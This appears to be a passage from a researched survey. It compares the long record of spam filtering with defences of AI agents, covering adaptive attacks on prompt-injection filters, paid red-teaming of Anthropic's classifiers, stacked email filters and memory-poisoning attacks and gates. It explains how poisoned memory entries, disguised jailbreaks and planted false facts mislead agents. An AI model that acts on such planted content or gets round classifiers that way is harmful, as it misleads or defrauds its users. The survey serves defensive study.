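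Four of the 12 were separate filters that could screen an agent's input. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful, so a filter could have caught them only by blocking many more legitimate texts. Nasr and colleagues still consider such filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them despite having only limited information about the defences. Secrecy helped a little in another test, of a defence that relied on attackers not knowing how it worked. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

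### Hours of work to break a maintained guard

These 12 defences stayed as published, whereas Anthropic has kept changing its own, which focuses on chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It trains classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19, and added 23.7% to computing costs.

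Anthropic then paid people to look for ways around it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what those people found. The output classifier had read answers without the questions, so the company tried an "exchange" classifier that reads both. To save money, it later put a cheaper classifier in front to pass only suspicious conversations to the expensive one. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

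| Version | Attackers' queries | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Exchange classifier in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Anthropic had set the thresholds of the first two versions to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, 0.1%, so the exchange classifier didn't gain by being stricter. But the flaw counts are small. If those two versions were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of their 15 flaws about a quarter of the time by chance.

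Attacks also took longer to find. Testers found four attacks on the earlier version that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by their own count. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No tester in the paid programme found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version, but outside experts did, using automated tools and much effort.

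The final version also uses signals from inside the model it guards. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power. After more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no paid tester had got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. That does not prove the system is safe, since outside experts succeeded against the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues also all work at Anthropic.

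Disguises also make attacks less effective, as when spammers garble a pitch. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a test of difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the guard may therefore receive worse instructions from the model. The gap between the two scores suggests that somebody may find a disguise that does less damage.

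### What attackers could do and what they bother to do

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take, and they assumed an attacker with a large supply of computing power. For the separate filters, their automated attack also received the filter's score after each attempt. A success rate above 90% under those conditions describes the worst case and doesn't predict how many hostile emails or web pages would succeed against an agent in use. The emails that Park and colleagues collected show what attackers do when their time costs money, and most of those emails ask the reader to click a link.

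Attackers who stick to simple methods may do so because better ones aren't yet profitable, but language models are changing that. At 2008 sending rates, Storm's pharmacy spam cost about $2.65 per visit to the shop. The model's personalised emails cost 29 cents per click. The comparison is crude, since Storm's messages had to get past filters and advertised drugs to strangers, while the university let the test emails through and the attacker's list was already clean. But the personalised emails cost only 3 cents each, so the low share of personalised phishing may not last. Personalisation will still make little sense for selling pills, but much more for stealing passwords or redirecting a company's payments.

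The worst case matters most where one success is enough. A person seeking help with a biological weapon needs to get past the classifier only once, and a hundred hours of work may not deter them. The same is true of someone attacking an agent that can move large sums of money. A provider can make it harder to find a working attack by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, a risk Anthropic's paid testers didn't face in the same way. But once someone finds an attack that works on most questions, anyone who learns of it can use it until the provider fixes the weakness.

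ChatGPT is less than four years old, the Barracuda measurements stop in April 2025, and Anthropic published its first constitutional classifiers in January 2025. None of these studies tracks one defense through years of attacks, as the spam archives made possible for SpamAssassin. Four years after Graham published "A Plan for Spam", image spam was getting past text filters and the volume of spam was doubling. Anyone judging the contest then would probably have expected the spammers to win.

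## Do stacked filters multiply protection?

Anthropic put several classifiers around one model, and many companies add a second spam filter to the one built into their email service. Both hope that the next layer will catch what the first misses. How much a second filter helps depends largely on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first, and neither filter's catch rate measures that.

### The arithmetic of layers

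Suppose an item has to pass two filters, each of which misses 5% of hostile items. If their errors are independent, an item that got past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, then gets through. In general:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the first filter misses 5% of hostile items and the second misses 80% of those, 4% get through both (5% × 80%). Tested alone, the second filter would still catch 95% of hostile items, but behind the first it catches only 20% of those that reach it.

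False positives add up, because either filter can block an item. If each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate items and their errors are independent, together they block 1% plus 1% of the remaining 99%, or 1.99%. Overlap helps the defender here, since two filters that wrongly block the same items together block only 1%.

For 45,000 spam messages and 55,000 legitimate ones, the results are:

| Filters | Spam let through | Legitimate messages stopped |
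|---|---|---|
| One | 2,250 | 550 |
| Two, with independent errors | 113 | 1,095 |
| Two, when 80% of the first filter's misses also pass the second | 1,800 | 550 to 1,095 |

In the last row, the second filter stops 450 more spam messages and up to 545 more legitimate ones. A defender could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors were independent, this would reduce false positives to 0.01% but raise misses to 9.75%.

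### Why filters make the same mistakes

Filters that have nothing in common can still fail together, because some items are harder to catch than others. A short, plain purchase order from a hijacked business account, for example, contains few signs of fraud for any filter to detect. Suppose 90% of hostile items are easy and two filters both catch all of them, but each catches only a random half of the rest. Each filter then misses 5% of hostile items, and 2.5% get past both, ten times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

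Shared components and training data increase the overlap. Three of the products in Răileanu and Luca's June 2026 test use the same free antivirus engine, ClamAV. One of them, Bluepex, also uses Bitdefender's engine. It missed two malicious attachments while Bitdefender's own product missed none, so a shared engine doesn't make two products identical. N-able entered two products that scored the same in every category. Equal scores don't prove that they missed the same emails, but a customer who bought both would probably gain very little.

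Different filters also trust the same senders. An attacker sent the fake notice through Jira, and in the December 2025 test, Răileanu and Luca similarly found a false insurance refund sent through Freshservice, another system for support requests.

During the same test, a fake Office 365 renewal notice got past most of the products for more than two hours. Trust in the sender can't explain the misses, because the email failed a check of whether the sending computer was allowed to use the sender's domain. The email didn't contain the phishing page, which loaded only when someone opened an attached file. If each product independently missed one message in 1,000, a message would almost never get past most of them. But SEPPmail's product missed only one message in the entire test, so it evidently stopped this campaign, and a customer's choice of second filter would have mattered more than having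 two.

An attacker who can test messages against stacked filters can remove much of the benefit of independent errors. Suppose each rewording of a message has an independent 5% chance of passing each of two filters. If the attacker learns only whether the message arrived, finding one that passes both takes 400 attempts on average, compared with 20 for a single filter. If the attacker can test the filters separately, and can change one part of the message to pass each filter without affecting the other's result, it takes about 40.

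### What gets past Microsoft 365

Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) tested how much two products, from Elpha Secure and Coro, caught after Microsoft's filter had run. From 2 to 18 May 2026, the testers sent live email to mailboxes with Exchange Online Protection, the filter included with Microsoft 365 business accounts. They left out Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's more advanced filter. The two products connected to the mailboxes and could remove mail that Microsoft had let through.

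| Type of email | Sent | Passed Microsoft | Then stopped by Elpha | Then stopped by Coro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spam | 25,610 | 108 | 107 | 99 |
| Phishing | 3,704 | 0 | – | – |
| Malware | 234 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Legitimate | 376 | 371 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second filter to Microsoft's raised the share of spam caught by only about 0.4 percentage points, from 99.58% to 99.99% with Elpha and 99.96% with Coro. But Elpha removed 99% of the spam that Microsoft had missed, and Coro removed 92%.

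Coro's errors partly overlapped with Microsoft's. In Virus Bulletin's main test, which ran in the same fortnight, Coro missed 0.075% of all spam. If its errors were independent of Microsoft's, it should have caught all 108 remaining messages, or perhaps missed one. It missed nine, or 8.3%. Coro's product worked differently in the two tests, and with so few messages the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Still, that range is well above the 0.075% expected if the errors were independent, and far below the 80% in the earlier example.

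The zero for phishing depends on which emails Virus Bulletin counted. It excluded any email that Microsoft quarantined in even one of the test mailboxes. In the mailbox connected to Elpha's product, Microsoft delivered seven phishing emails, which this rule removed from the results. Microsoft also quarantined 5,510 spam messages in that mailbox and 10,323 in Coro's, although both received the same spam. Microsoft's filter evidently doesn't always treat identical emails the same way, so a single customer may see more get through than the table shows.

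The test emails also differed from ordinary mail. About 84% of the spam came from Project Honey Pot's traps, which receive few attacks written for one person. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* methodology page, the emails arrived from the tester's own server, and the original sending address appeared only in a header. Changing the recipient's name could also break the signature that proves which domain sent a message. These changes could have made Microsoft's filter look better or worse. Vendors join the public test on a commercial basis, so Virus Bulletin also has an interest in a market for added filters.

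### A small gain and a large share

Microsoft publishes similar figures from its customers' mail, with Defender for Office 365 as the first layer. It counts a catch when an added product moves a message to another folder, such as junk or deleted items, unless Defender had already marked that message as spam or malicious. Microsoft calculates the gain by dividing these catches by everything Defender caught. Over four reports, it puts the average gain at 0.29% for malicious mail and 0.68% for spam. The gain was 15% for promotional mail such as newsletters and coupons.

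The second report, Microsoft's *Clarity in complexity*, and the third, Microsoft's *From transparency to action*, also show who removed malicious mail that had already reached an inbox:

| Report | Gain, malicious mail | Gain, spam | Gain, promotional mail | Microsoft's share of removals from the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.30% | 0.51% | 20% | not given |
| December 2025 | 0.50% | 1.65% | 9.4% | 45% |
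| March 2026 | 0.24% | 0.29% | 13.7% | 70.8% |
| February to April 2026 | 0.13% | 0.28% | 16.85% | 96% |

The average for spam owes a lot to the December report. Without it, the figure would be 0.36%.

The gains from adding products look small as a share of everything Defender caught. In the December report, added products caught 500 malicious emails for every 100,000 that Defender caught, or 0.5%. Roughly the same emails made up 55% of the malicious mail removed from inboxes, and Microsoft's own later check removed the other 45%. So for every 100,000 malicious emails Defender caught, about 900 reached an inbox before being removed.

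In the latest report, the added products removed only 130 emails per 100,000, which was 4% of all removals. By the same calculation, Microsoft must have removed more than 3,000 itself, up from about 400 in the December report. The increase could mean that the later check now detects far more malicious mail, or that Defender delivers more of it in the first place. It could also come from Microsoft averaging percentages over several products, since such averages needn't fit together exactly.

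Microsoft sells Defender and gains if customers decide they need nothing else, although it also runs a partner scheme for some makers of added filters. The testing company SE Labs reviewed the method at Microsoft's request and welcomed the use of real threats, but all the data come from Microsoft.

### What the rival companies count

Proofpoint sells a filter that many customers place in front of Microsoft's, and it reports a gain that looks a hundred times larger. According to its *Seeing the Full Picture*, a median of 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft, across 696 customer assessments between July 2025 and April 2026.

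Both companies' figures could be true of the same mail. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 hostile emails are sophisticated attacks, and Proofpoint blocks and counts only those. If Microsoft misses 271 of them and catches everything else, 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint counts get past Microsoft, yet stopping those 271 adds only 0.27% to the number Microsoft catches. Proofpoint does seem to count more narrowly than Microsoft, because it matches distinct threats and concentrates on advanced ones. It puts Microsoft's misses at 408 advanced threats a year per 1,000 users, or about one per person every two and a half years.

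The 27.1% probably overstates what a typical customer would gain. Proofpoint collected the data in trials for potential customers, and companies that agree to a trial may already doubt their current filter. Proofpoint says its method also measures the threats that Microsoft caught and Proofpoint missed, but it gives no figure for them.

Proofpoint also reports a median delay of 41.7 minutes, which it explains in two incompatible ways. In one place, it is how long Microsoft took to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, and in another, it is how long the threats sat in Microsoft's inboxes before Proofpoint judged them malicious. Microsoft's later check can act up to 48 hours after delivery, so the second version doesn't support Proofpoint's conclusion that the check would not have removed the threats.

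Its objection to Microsoft's method is stronger. Microsoft can't see what a filter in front of it has already blocked, so a count made inside Microsoft 365 leaves those messages out. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* makes a related complaint about the company's own product, which connects to Microsoft 365 like the added filters in the benchmark but holds messages and quarantines malicious ones before delivery. Microsoft counts only messages that a product moves after delivery, so the benchmark omits most of what Check Point's product catches. Check Point sells that product, but its complaint is consistent with Microsoft's published definition.

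Microsoft and Proofpoint also each rely on their own detectors to decide what was hostile, so an attack that a company never recognises doesn't count as one of its misses. This may be why each company can report that it misses less than the other. Neither method can count the attacks that got past both companies, which matter most for judging a stack.

### When another filter is worth adding

A defender who wants to catch more hostile items could add a second filter or lower the threshold of the first. Adding a filter is better if it catches more of them for the same number of extra false positives. That is likely when the second filter measures something the first doesn't, such as where a link finally leads or whether a supplier's bank details have changed.

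In Virus Bulletin's test, the added products had very little spam left to catch, so even a few false positives could outweigh the benefit. At the rates in that test, about 190 of 45,000 spam messages would get past Microsoft, and Elpha's product would stop 188 of them. If it wrongly stopped more than 0.34% of 55,000 legitimate messages, it would block more legitimate mail than spam. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the product would do more harm than good at any rate above 0.034%. Elpha's product blocked none of the 371 legitimate messages in the test, which shows only that its true rate is probably below 0.8%. Virus Bulletin would need to test nearly 9,000 legitimate messages without a mistake to show that the rate is probably below 0.034%.

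One missed phishing or malware email may cost a company more than many delayed legitimate emails, so even a filter with a noticeable false positive rate can be worth having.

More layers don't help against mail that goes around them. Proofpoint describes attackers using Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature that lets printers and old programs deliver mail inside a company without proving who sent it. In some trials, Proofpoint saw such messages arrive without Microsoft scoring or logging them. If 0.5% of hostile mail takes such a route, that 0.5% will get through even when every filter on the main route is perfect.

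### Checking again after delivery

Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* describes how Microsoft removes messages after delivery. The purge checks mail delivered in the last 48 hours against spam and malware signatures that Microsoft keeps updating. It quarantines messages with malware and acts on phishing whether or not the recipient has read them, but it moves ordinary spam only if it is unread.

A later check can catch messages that another filter on arrival would miss, because it can use evidence that didn't exist when the message arrived. Other recipients may have reported the campaign, or a harmless page behind a link may have turned into a phishing page. Even rerunning the same filter can therefore catch some of the messages it missed the first time. Attackers who test a message against current filters before sending it still can't test it against signatures added later.

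Another filter on incoming mail can only block more of it, while a later review can also correct false positives. By default, people can look through the messages that Microsoft quarantined as spam and release the legitimate ones, but this helps only if somebody checks the quarantine.

Adding a filter can also disable the purge. Some companies send their mail through another firm's filter first and tell Microsoft to skip its own spam filtering. The purge then doesn't act on the messages that Microsoft is most confident are phishing. Lists of trusted senders can also override it. A company's own settings may therefore leave it with one layer of protection when it believes it has three.

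The purge can't undo what happened while a message was in the inbox. If a quarter of the people who will fall for an email do so in the first 42 minutes, removing it at that point prevents at most three quarters of the harm. Proofpoint argues that only blocking before delivery can contain attacks aimed at AI assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. An assistant that reads mail as soon as it arrives may have acted on a message before the purge removes it, and removing the email doesn't recall a payment or erase what the assistant has copied elsewhere.

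## Gates on an AI agent's memory: how they work and how they test

A gate on an AI agent's memory has to keep hostile text out or stop it from doing harm once it is in. Memory gates don't have a record of use comparable to spam filters', and most of the evidence about them comes from laboratory tests published in 2026.

### From an email to an action

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that reads an email falsely saying a colleague's address has changed. The new address belongs to an attacker. The assistant stores the change as a note. Weeks later, when the user asks it to write to the colleague, it finds the note in its memory and sends the message to the attacker, who has done nothing since sending the first email.

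*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of these attacks, describes four situations in which agents store things. A text may contain an instruction to remember something. The agent's standing instructions may require it to keep whatever seems relevant. The agent may summarise a long session when it runs out of room or the session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. The attacker has to write something that looks like a command only in the first case.

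Many attacks fail even without a gate, because the planted text has to survive several steps:

share of attacks that succeed = share stored × share of those retrieved × share of those acted on

Memory software often rewrites text before storing it, which can remove the words that a later search would have matched. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this effect for four published attacks on four memory systems. Later searches found the hostile text 93% of the time when the researchers put it straight into memory, and 78% of the time when the memory software processed it first.

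### Where a gate can stand

A defender can put a gate at any point on this path:

| Point on the path | What the gate checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The item arrives | Who sent it or where it came from | A hijacked account that the agent trusts |
| The agent reads the text | Signs of hidden commands | A false statement that contains no command |
| The agent proposes an entry | Whether a model judges the entry safe and useful | An entry that is harmless by itself |
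| The agent retrieves the entry | Whether it fits the request and has a reliable source | An entry that an earlier gate wrongly marked as trusted |
| The agent is about to act | Whether the planned action is suspicious or exceeds its permissions | A normal action with one false detail |

AM-Sentry, a set of gates that Torres and colleagues designed, shows how a defender can combine some of these checks. In its middle version, a model gives each proposed entry four scores between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule makes the decision:

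value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trust

danger = type × (1 − origin)

The agent stores the entry only if its value is above 0.4 and its danger is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction and 0.1 for contact details. The origin score is 1.0 for something the user said and 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender. An instruction in such an email has a danger of 0.8, so the gate rejects it.

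A changed address from the same sender has a danger of only 0.08. If the model also rates the address as essential, the entry's value is at least 0.6, and the gate accepts it even with a trust score of zero. The rule therefore treats contact details as nearly harmless, although the attacker in the opening example planted a false address. The strictest version of AM-Sentry checks directly whether an entry could redirect messages. It also uses a second model to look for signs that the text has manipulated the first.

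### What the attacks exploit

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by when the harm becomes visible. An openly hostile entry is harmful by itself, so a good gate could recognise it before the agent stores it.

Other entries are harmful only in combination. An attacker might write in one entry that a company has a second server, in another that this server is faster, and in a third what its address is. Each entry is plausible, but together they can lead the agent to send its work to the attacker's server. The attack works only if the agent retrieves all the entries at once. In 39% of the combination cases that Gao and colleagues ran against gates at the point of storage, the entries got into memory but the agent didn't retrieve all of them together.

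An entry can also have no effect until something triggers it. A note about how to send the month-end report, for example, does nothing until somebody asks for that report. When the agent proposes storing the note, the gate can judge only its wording, and a genuine office rule might be worded the same way.

An agent's memory drifts slowly through the agent's own work. Dash and colleagues describe agents that revise a skill each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. If an attacker gets a harmful step into the skill, later revisions build on it. Repetition can have a similar effect when an agent summarises a session, because a claim that appears several times looks important. A gate that compares each change only with the previous version may not detect that many small changes have added up to a harmful procedure.

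### An attack on an almost empty memory

MINJA, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known attack of this kind. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory, and needs no direct access to that memory. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that 98.2% of attempts were stored and 76.8% succeeded on average. AgentPoison, an earlier attack, succeeded 62.6% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned, but Torres and colleagues object that such an attacker needs direct access to the memory.

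Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, questioned how realistic the MINJA tests were. They used an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records, and tried to make it confuse one patient with another. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 53% on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient under attack, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%.

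The legitimate entries helped because the agent retrieved only the three entries closest to the question. When it retrieved ten, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% and 27%. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to poison.

That may hold for their agent, but probably not for agents in general. They tested one pair of patients and one question, with 50 versions of the attack. Their agent also chose entries by counting how many characters differed from the question, whereas many memory systems compare meanings. Zang and colleagues filled each memory with 1,000 legitimate entries, some of which contained the correct answers, and tuned their hostile texts to be retrieved anyway. Their attack succeeded 73% of the time on average. With 3,000 entries, it still succeeded 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the set-up. A well-filled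 memory seems to protect well against a crude attack but much less against one designed to compete with legitimate entries.

Results for the same attack also vary widely between research teams. Torres and colleagues got their own attack, GhostWriter, into memory 98% of the time, and it changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. When Zang and colleagues ran GhostWriter as a comparison, the figures were 42% and 32%. The two teams used different models, tasks and amounts of competing memory, so neither result is a general success rate.

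### Filters that look for commands

Many developers already screen what their agents read for prompt injection, so Dash and colleagues tested whether those filters also stop memory poisoning. Their strong-signal attacks contain commands, conditions or heavy repetition, while their weak-signal attacks look like ordinary facts, past experiences or task steps. They tested four filters, along with versions of three of them that they had retrained or adapted for memory poisoning.

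| Filter | Attacks caught | Legitimate items flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 5.3% | 48% | 47% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 8.7% | 73% | 43% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1.0% | 84% | 43% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 2.7% | 74% | 42% |

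DataFilter flagged legitimate items more than twice as often as hostile ones. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, did best, but if attacks are rare, even its 1% false positive rate would produce many more false alarms than correct detections. Retraining PIGuard made it much better at catching weak signals, but its false positive rate rose sixteenfold.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap in detection between commands and plain statements. PromptArmor, running on an OpenAI model, detected 85% of their texts that gave direct orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter detected none of either kind. An ordinary prompt injection almost always failed against three of their five agents, but those agents still relied on false information from their own memory.

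### How freely an agent remembers

Dash and colleagues also ran 3,240 attack cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged across attack classes, OpenClaw stored the hostile content 34% of the time and HERMES 67%. Stored content affected a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives a success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

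The difference comes from how the agents handle memory. HERMES has looser rules than OpenClaw about what to keep, and it loads its stored notes at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. Neither agent had an added gate in this test, so an agent's ordinary memory settings can matter as much as a filter.

Remembering less makes an agent's memory less useful, but Dash and colleagues didn't measure how much useful information OpenClaw failed to keep or look up. They also used only one model, and in some kinds of task they gave the agent the hostile text as labelled, untrusted data instead of having the agent fetch it.

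### When a model decides what to store

A model that judges each entry can consider what the entry would do as well as how it is worded. Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry with five memory agents and four models, using 16 attack scenarios delivered by email or calendar invitation. With the strictest rules, an average of 15% of hostile entries got into memory on three of the models, and 77% did on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Adding a check at retrieval brought the share of successful attacks below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama.

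The agents lost little usefulness. For the agent reported in most detail, the score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that test covered an invented five-day working week, which is too short to show what an agent loses if its gate rejects useful notes for a year. Under the simplest rules, Llama rejected both hostile and legitimate entries.

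Sunil and colleagues had much worse results with gates that scored how far to trust an entry. They sent the same 101 hostile queries to two versions of their hospital agent, each using its own model as the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including benign ones, which kept the memory clean but left it empty.

With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gate accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those were hostile. Even if all 69 rejected entries were hostile, the gate caught only 56% of the attacks. It also gave every accepted entry the maximum trust score, so a later check that relied on those scores would have let all 54 through.

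### No single stage is enough

Gao and colleagues compared gates at several stages across 1,227 cases, ten models and three kinds of memory. The table shows how often each type of attack succeeded and how often the agent answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | Openly hostile entry | Combination | Trigger | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 94.4% |
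| Prefer reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% | 94.0% |
| Filter out unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% | 94.0% |
| Check consistency before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% | 93.7% |
| Have a model judge each entry before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% | 93.8% |
| Source preference, unusual-entry filter and consistency check together | 4% | 12% | 14% | 93.8% |

The consistency check stopped most openly hostile entries but was less effective against attacks with a trigger and combinations. Preferring reliable sources hardly affected attacks with a trigger but worked better than the consistency check against combinations. Gao and colleagues conclude that no single family of defences covers every stage.

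The combined defence did best overall, cutting successful attacks from 63% to 11%. Against it, 12% of combination attacks succeeded. If its three parts had made independent errors, only about 3% would have, so the parts evidently missed many of the same attacks. The combined defence did slightly better against triggers than independent errors would predict, with 14% succeeding instead of 18%.

These defences barely reduced the share of correct answers. That share doesn't measure false positives, though, because an agent can still answer a test question correctly after its gate has rejected a useful entry that the question didn't require. One defence, however, which filtered text by how statistically unusual it was, cut correct answers to 61% in its standard form and still let 59% of attacks succeed.

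*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) analyses a separate set of 2,520 runs in which attacks with a trigger also did well. The runs tested nine open models with no defence and with each of six defences, and 76% of the attacks succeeded. Even if every attack on an undefended agent succeeded, at least 72% of attacks on defended agents must have succeeded too. Every session included an attack, so the runs can't be used to measure false positives.

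The eight defences that Zang and colleagues tested also left most of their attack's success intact. Without any defence, it succeeded in 67% to 73% of cases across four set-ups. The table shows the ranges for seven of the defences:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a general safety filter | 59–63% |
| A model looking for attempts to manipulate memory | 51–57% |
| An instruction to distrust retrieved memories | 53–61% |
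| A comparison of several lines of reasoning before acting | 51–57% |
| Labels marking entries that came from tools | 51–56% |
| Giving older entries less weight | 49–66% |
| Detecting and merging contradictory entries | 41–48% |

The eighth, another filter for statistically unusual text, had little effect. These results count only attacks, so they don't show how many true entries a defender would lose by merging contradictory ones. For example, when a colleague changes address, the new entry is true but contradicts the old one.

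Several differences could explain the gap between this 41% and the 11% in *MemPoison*. Zang and colleagues tested each defence alone and tuned the hostile text to survive storage, retrieval and use together. Gao and colleagues used a fixed set of cases and combined three defences. The tasks and models also differed, so the results don't show which difference mattered most.

### Many sessions and many agents

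Most of these tests plant an entry and then check one later task, but *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through 155 sequences of up to 60 work sessions after a tool returns a single hostile text. It distinguishes an original entry that stays in memory from copies the agent creates later. For instance, an agent may act on a hostile note and then record what it did, which puts the attacker's aim into a new entry that would remain if the original were deleted.

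None of the five memory systems tested was immune, although the effects varied considerably. Tuning the text to a particular system increased the attacker's success rate by about 2% to 31%.

Copies can also spread between agents. *MEMSAD* (2026) simulates 20 agents that start with five hostile entries among about 200 others and sometimes save retrieved entries again. Without a defence, half of the agents had encountered hostile content by step 5, and all of them had by step 30, the last. At its normal setting, a detector of unusual entries quarantined five entries and cut new hostile copies from 23 to 18, but the content still reached every agent just as quickly. A stricter setting, meant to represent several defences combined, stopped the spread completely, but probably with more false positives.

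### Attackers who practise

None of the attackers in these defence tests changed their methods after studying the gate. Torres and colleagues say they tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who didn't know about it. Zang and colleagues prepared their texts on undefended agents. Dash and Gao and their colleagues used fixed collections of cases. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested once they adapted their attacks, so the low attack success rates against memory gates may not last.

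An outsider can't easily see whether someone's private assistant has stored an email, so its gate is hard to probe directly. But much memory software is free to download, so an attacker can practise on a copy. Zang and colleagues practised this way, without any feedback from the agents they later attacked. Their texts succeeded 58% to 64% of the time even when they had practised on neither the agent's software nor its models.

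When Zang and colleagues kept tuning their attack on a copy of an agent until it reached a much higher score, its success rate rose to 91% on an identical agent but fell to between 46% and 58% on others. Keeping the details of an agent's memory private may therefore help, though by these figures about half the attacks would still work.

The tests also give attackers advantages they wouldn't always have. The agent always reads the hostile text and later receives a request on the right subject. In Zang and colleagues' standard test, a tool returned the text as one of only three items. With ten items, the attack's success rate fell to about 50%.

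### Demonstrations and real attacks

Dash and colleagues mention incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Security researchers demonstrated the Gemini and Bedrock attacks, which isn't evidence that criminals were using them. Microsoft's security team has reported on recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants memories that make an assistant favour a particular product or source. The motive resembles a spammer's more than a spy's. Each biased answer may be worth little, but one stored entry can influence many answers.

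Torres and colleagues also cite a June 2026 report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support chatbot into giving them access. They present it as a case of an agent misled by false information, not of a poisoned memory. None of the laboratory studies measures how often attackers try to poison the memories of agents in use, so a success rate of 60% or 73% doesn't show how common such attacks are. Attackers who can succeed in one conversation may have little reason to plant a note and wait weeks for an agent to use it.

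## What the long record implies for memory gates

Nobody has years of results from memory gates in use. The record of spam filters can substitute for such results only if the conditions that kept those filters working also hold for an agent's memory.

| Condition | Email | Agent memory | Known or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attacks to learn from | A large provider sees millions of hostile messages a day | Mostly laboratory attacks and demonstrations | Known for now, but real attacks may grow |
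| Quick, honest labels | Users report much of the spam they see | Users rarely see entries, and harm may come weeks later | The delay is known, but how often users notice is conjecture |
| Pooled reports | One customer's report can protect the others | A large assistant provider could do the same, but memories are private | Conjecture |
| Signals that are costly to fake | A sender's history and domain signature | An entry's origin, if the system records it | Tested in the laboratory |
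| A cost for each failed attempt | Small, such as a blocked address | Close to none for the author of a web page | Conjecture |
| Errors that can be undone | The provider can remove a message | Summaries and copies may survive deletion | Measured in the laboratory |

The lack of labelled attacks is probably the biggest problem. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names "ABC Travel Support" as the official provider for emergency bookings, and stores this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the company. The user has little reason to connect that advice with a page the assistant once read, so nobody reports the page, and the gate's owner has no examples of the trick to train on.

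A provider with millions of users might still notice that many assistants were trying to store the same claim. Mail providers recognise bulk spam in much the same way. This check would mean comparing users' private memories, though, and wouldn't help against a note aimed at one company.

Some designs do penalize failed attempts. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gives every agent that writes to a shared memory a trust score of 1, lowers it when the agent writes something suspicious, and stops the agent from writing once the score is below 0.3. A flagged entry lowers the score by up to 0.03, while consistent writing raises it by at most 0.01. By the published formula, an agent could have 27 entries in a row flagged before it lost access. This may work against a hostile agent. But if an honest agent has read a hostile web page, the agent is penalized and the page's author can try again without penalty.

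### A steady gate and a growing stock

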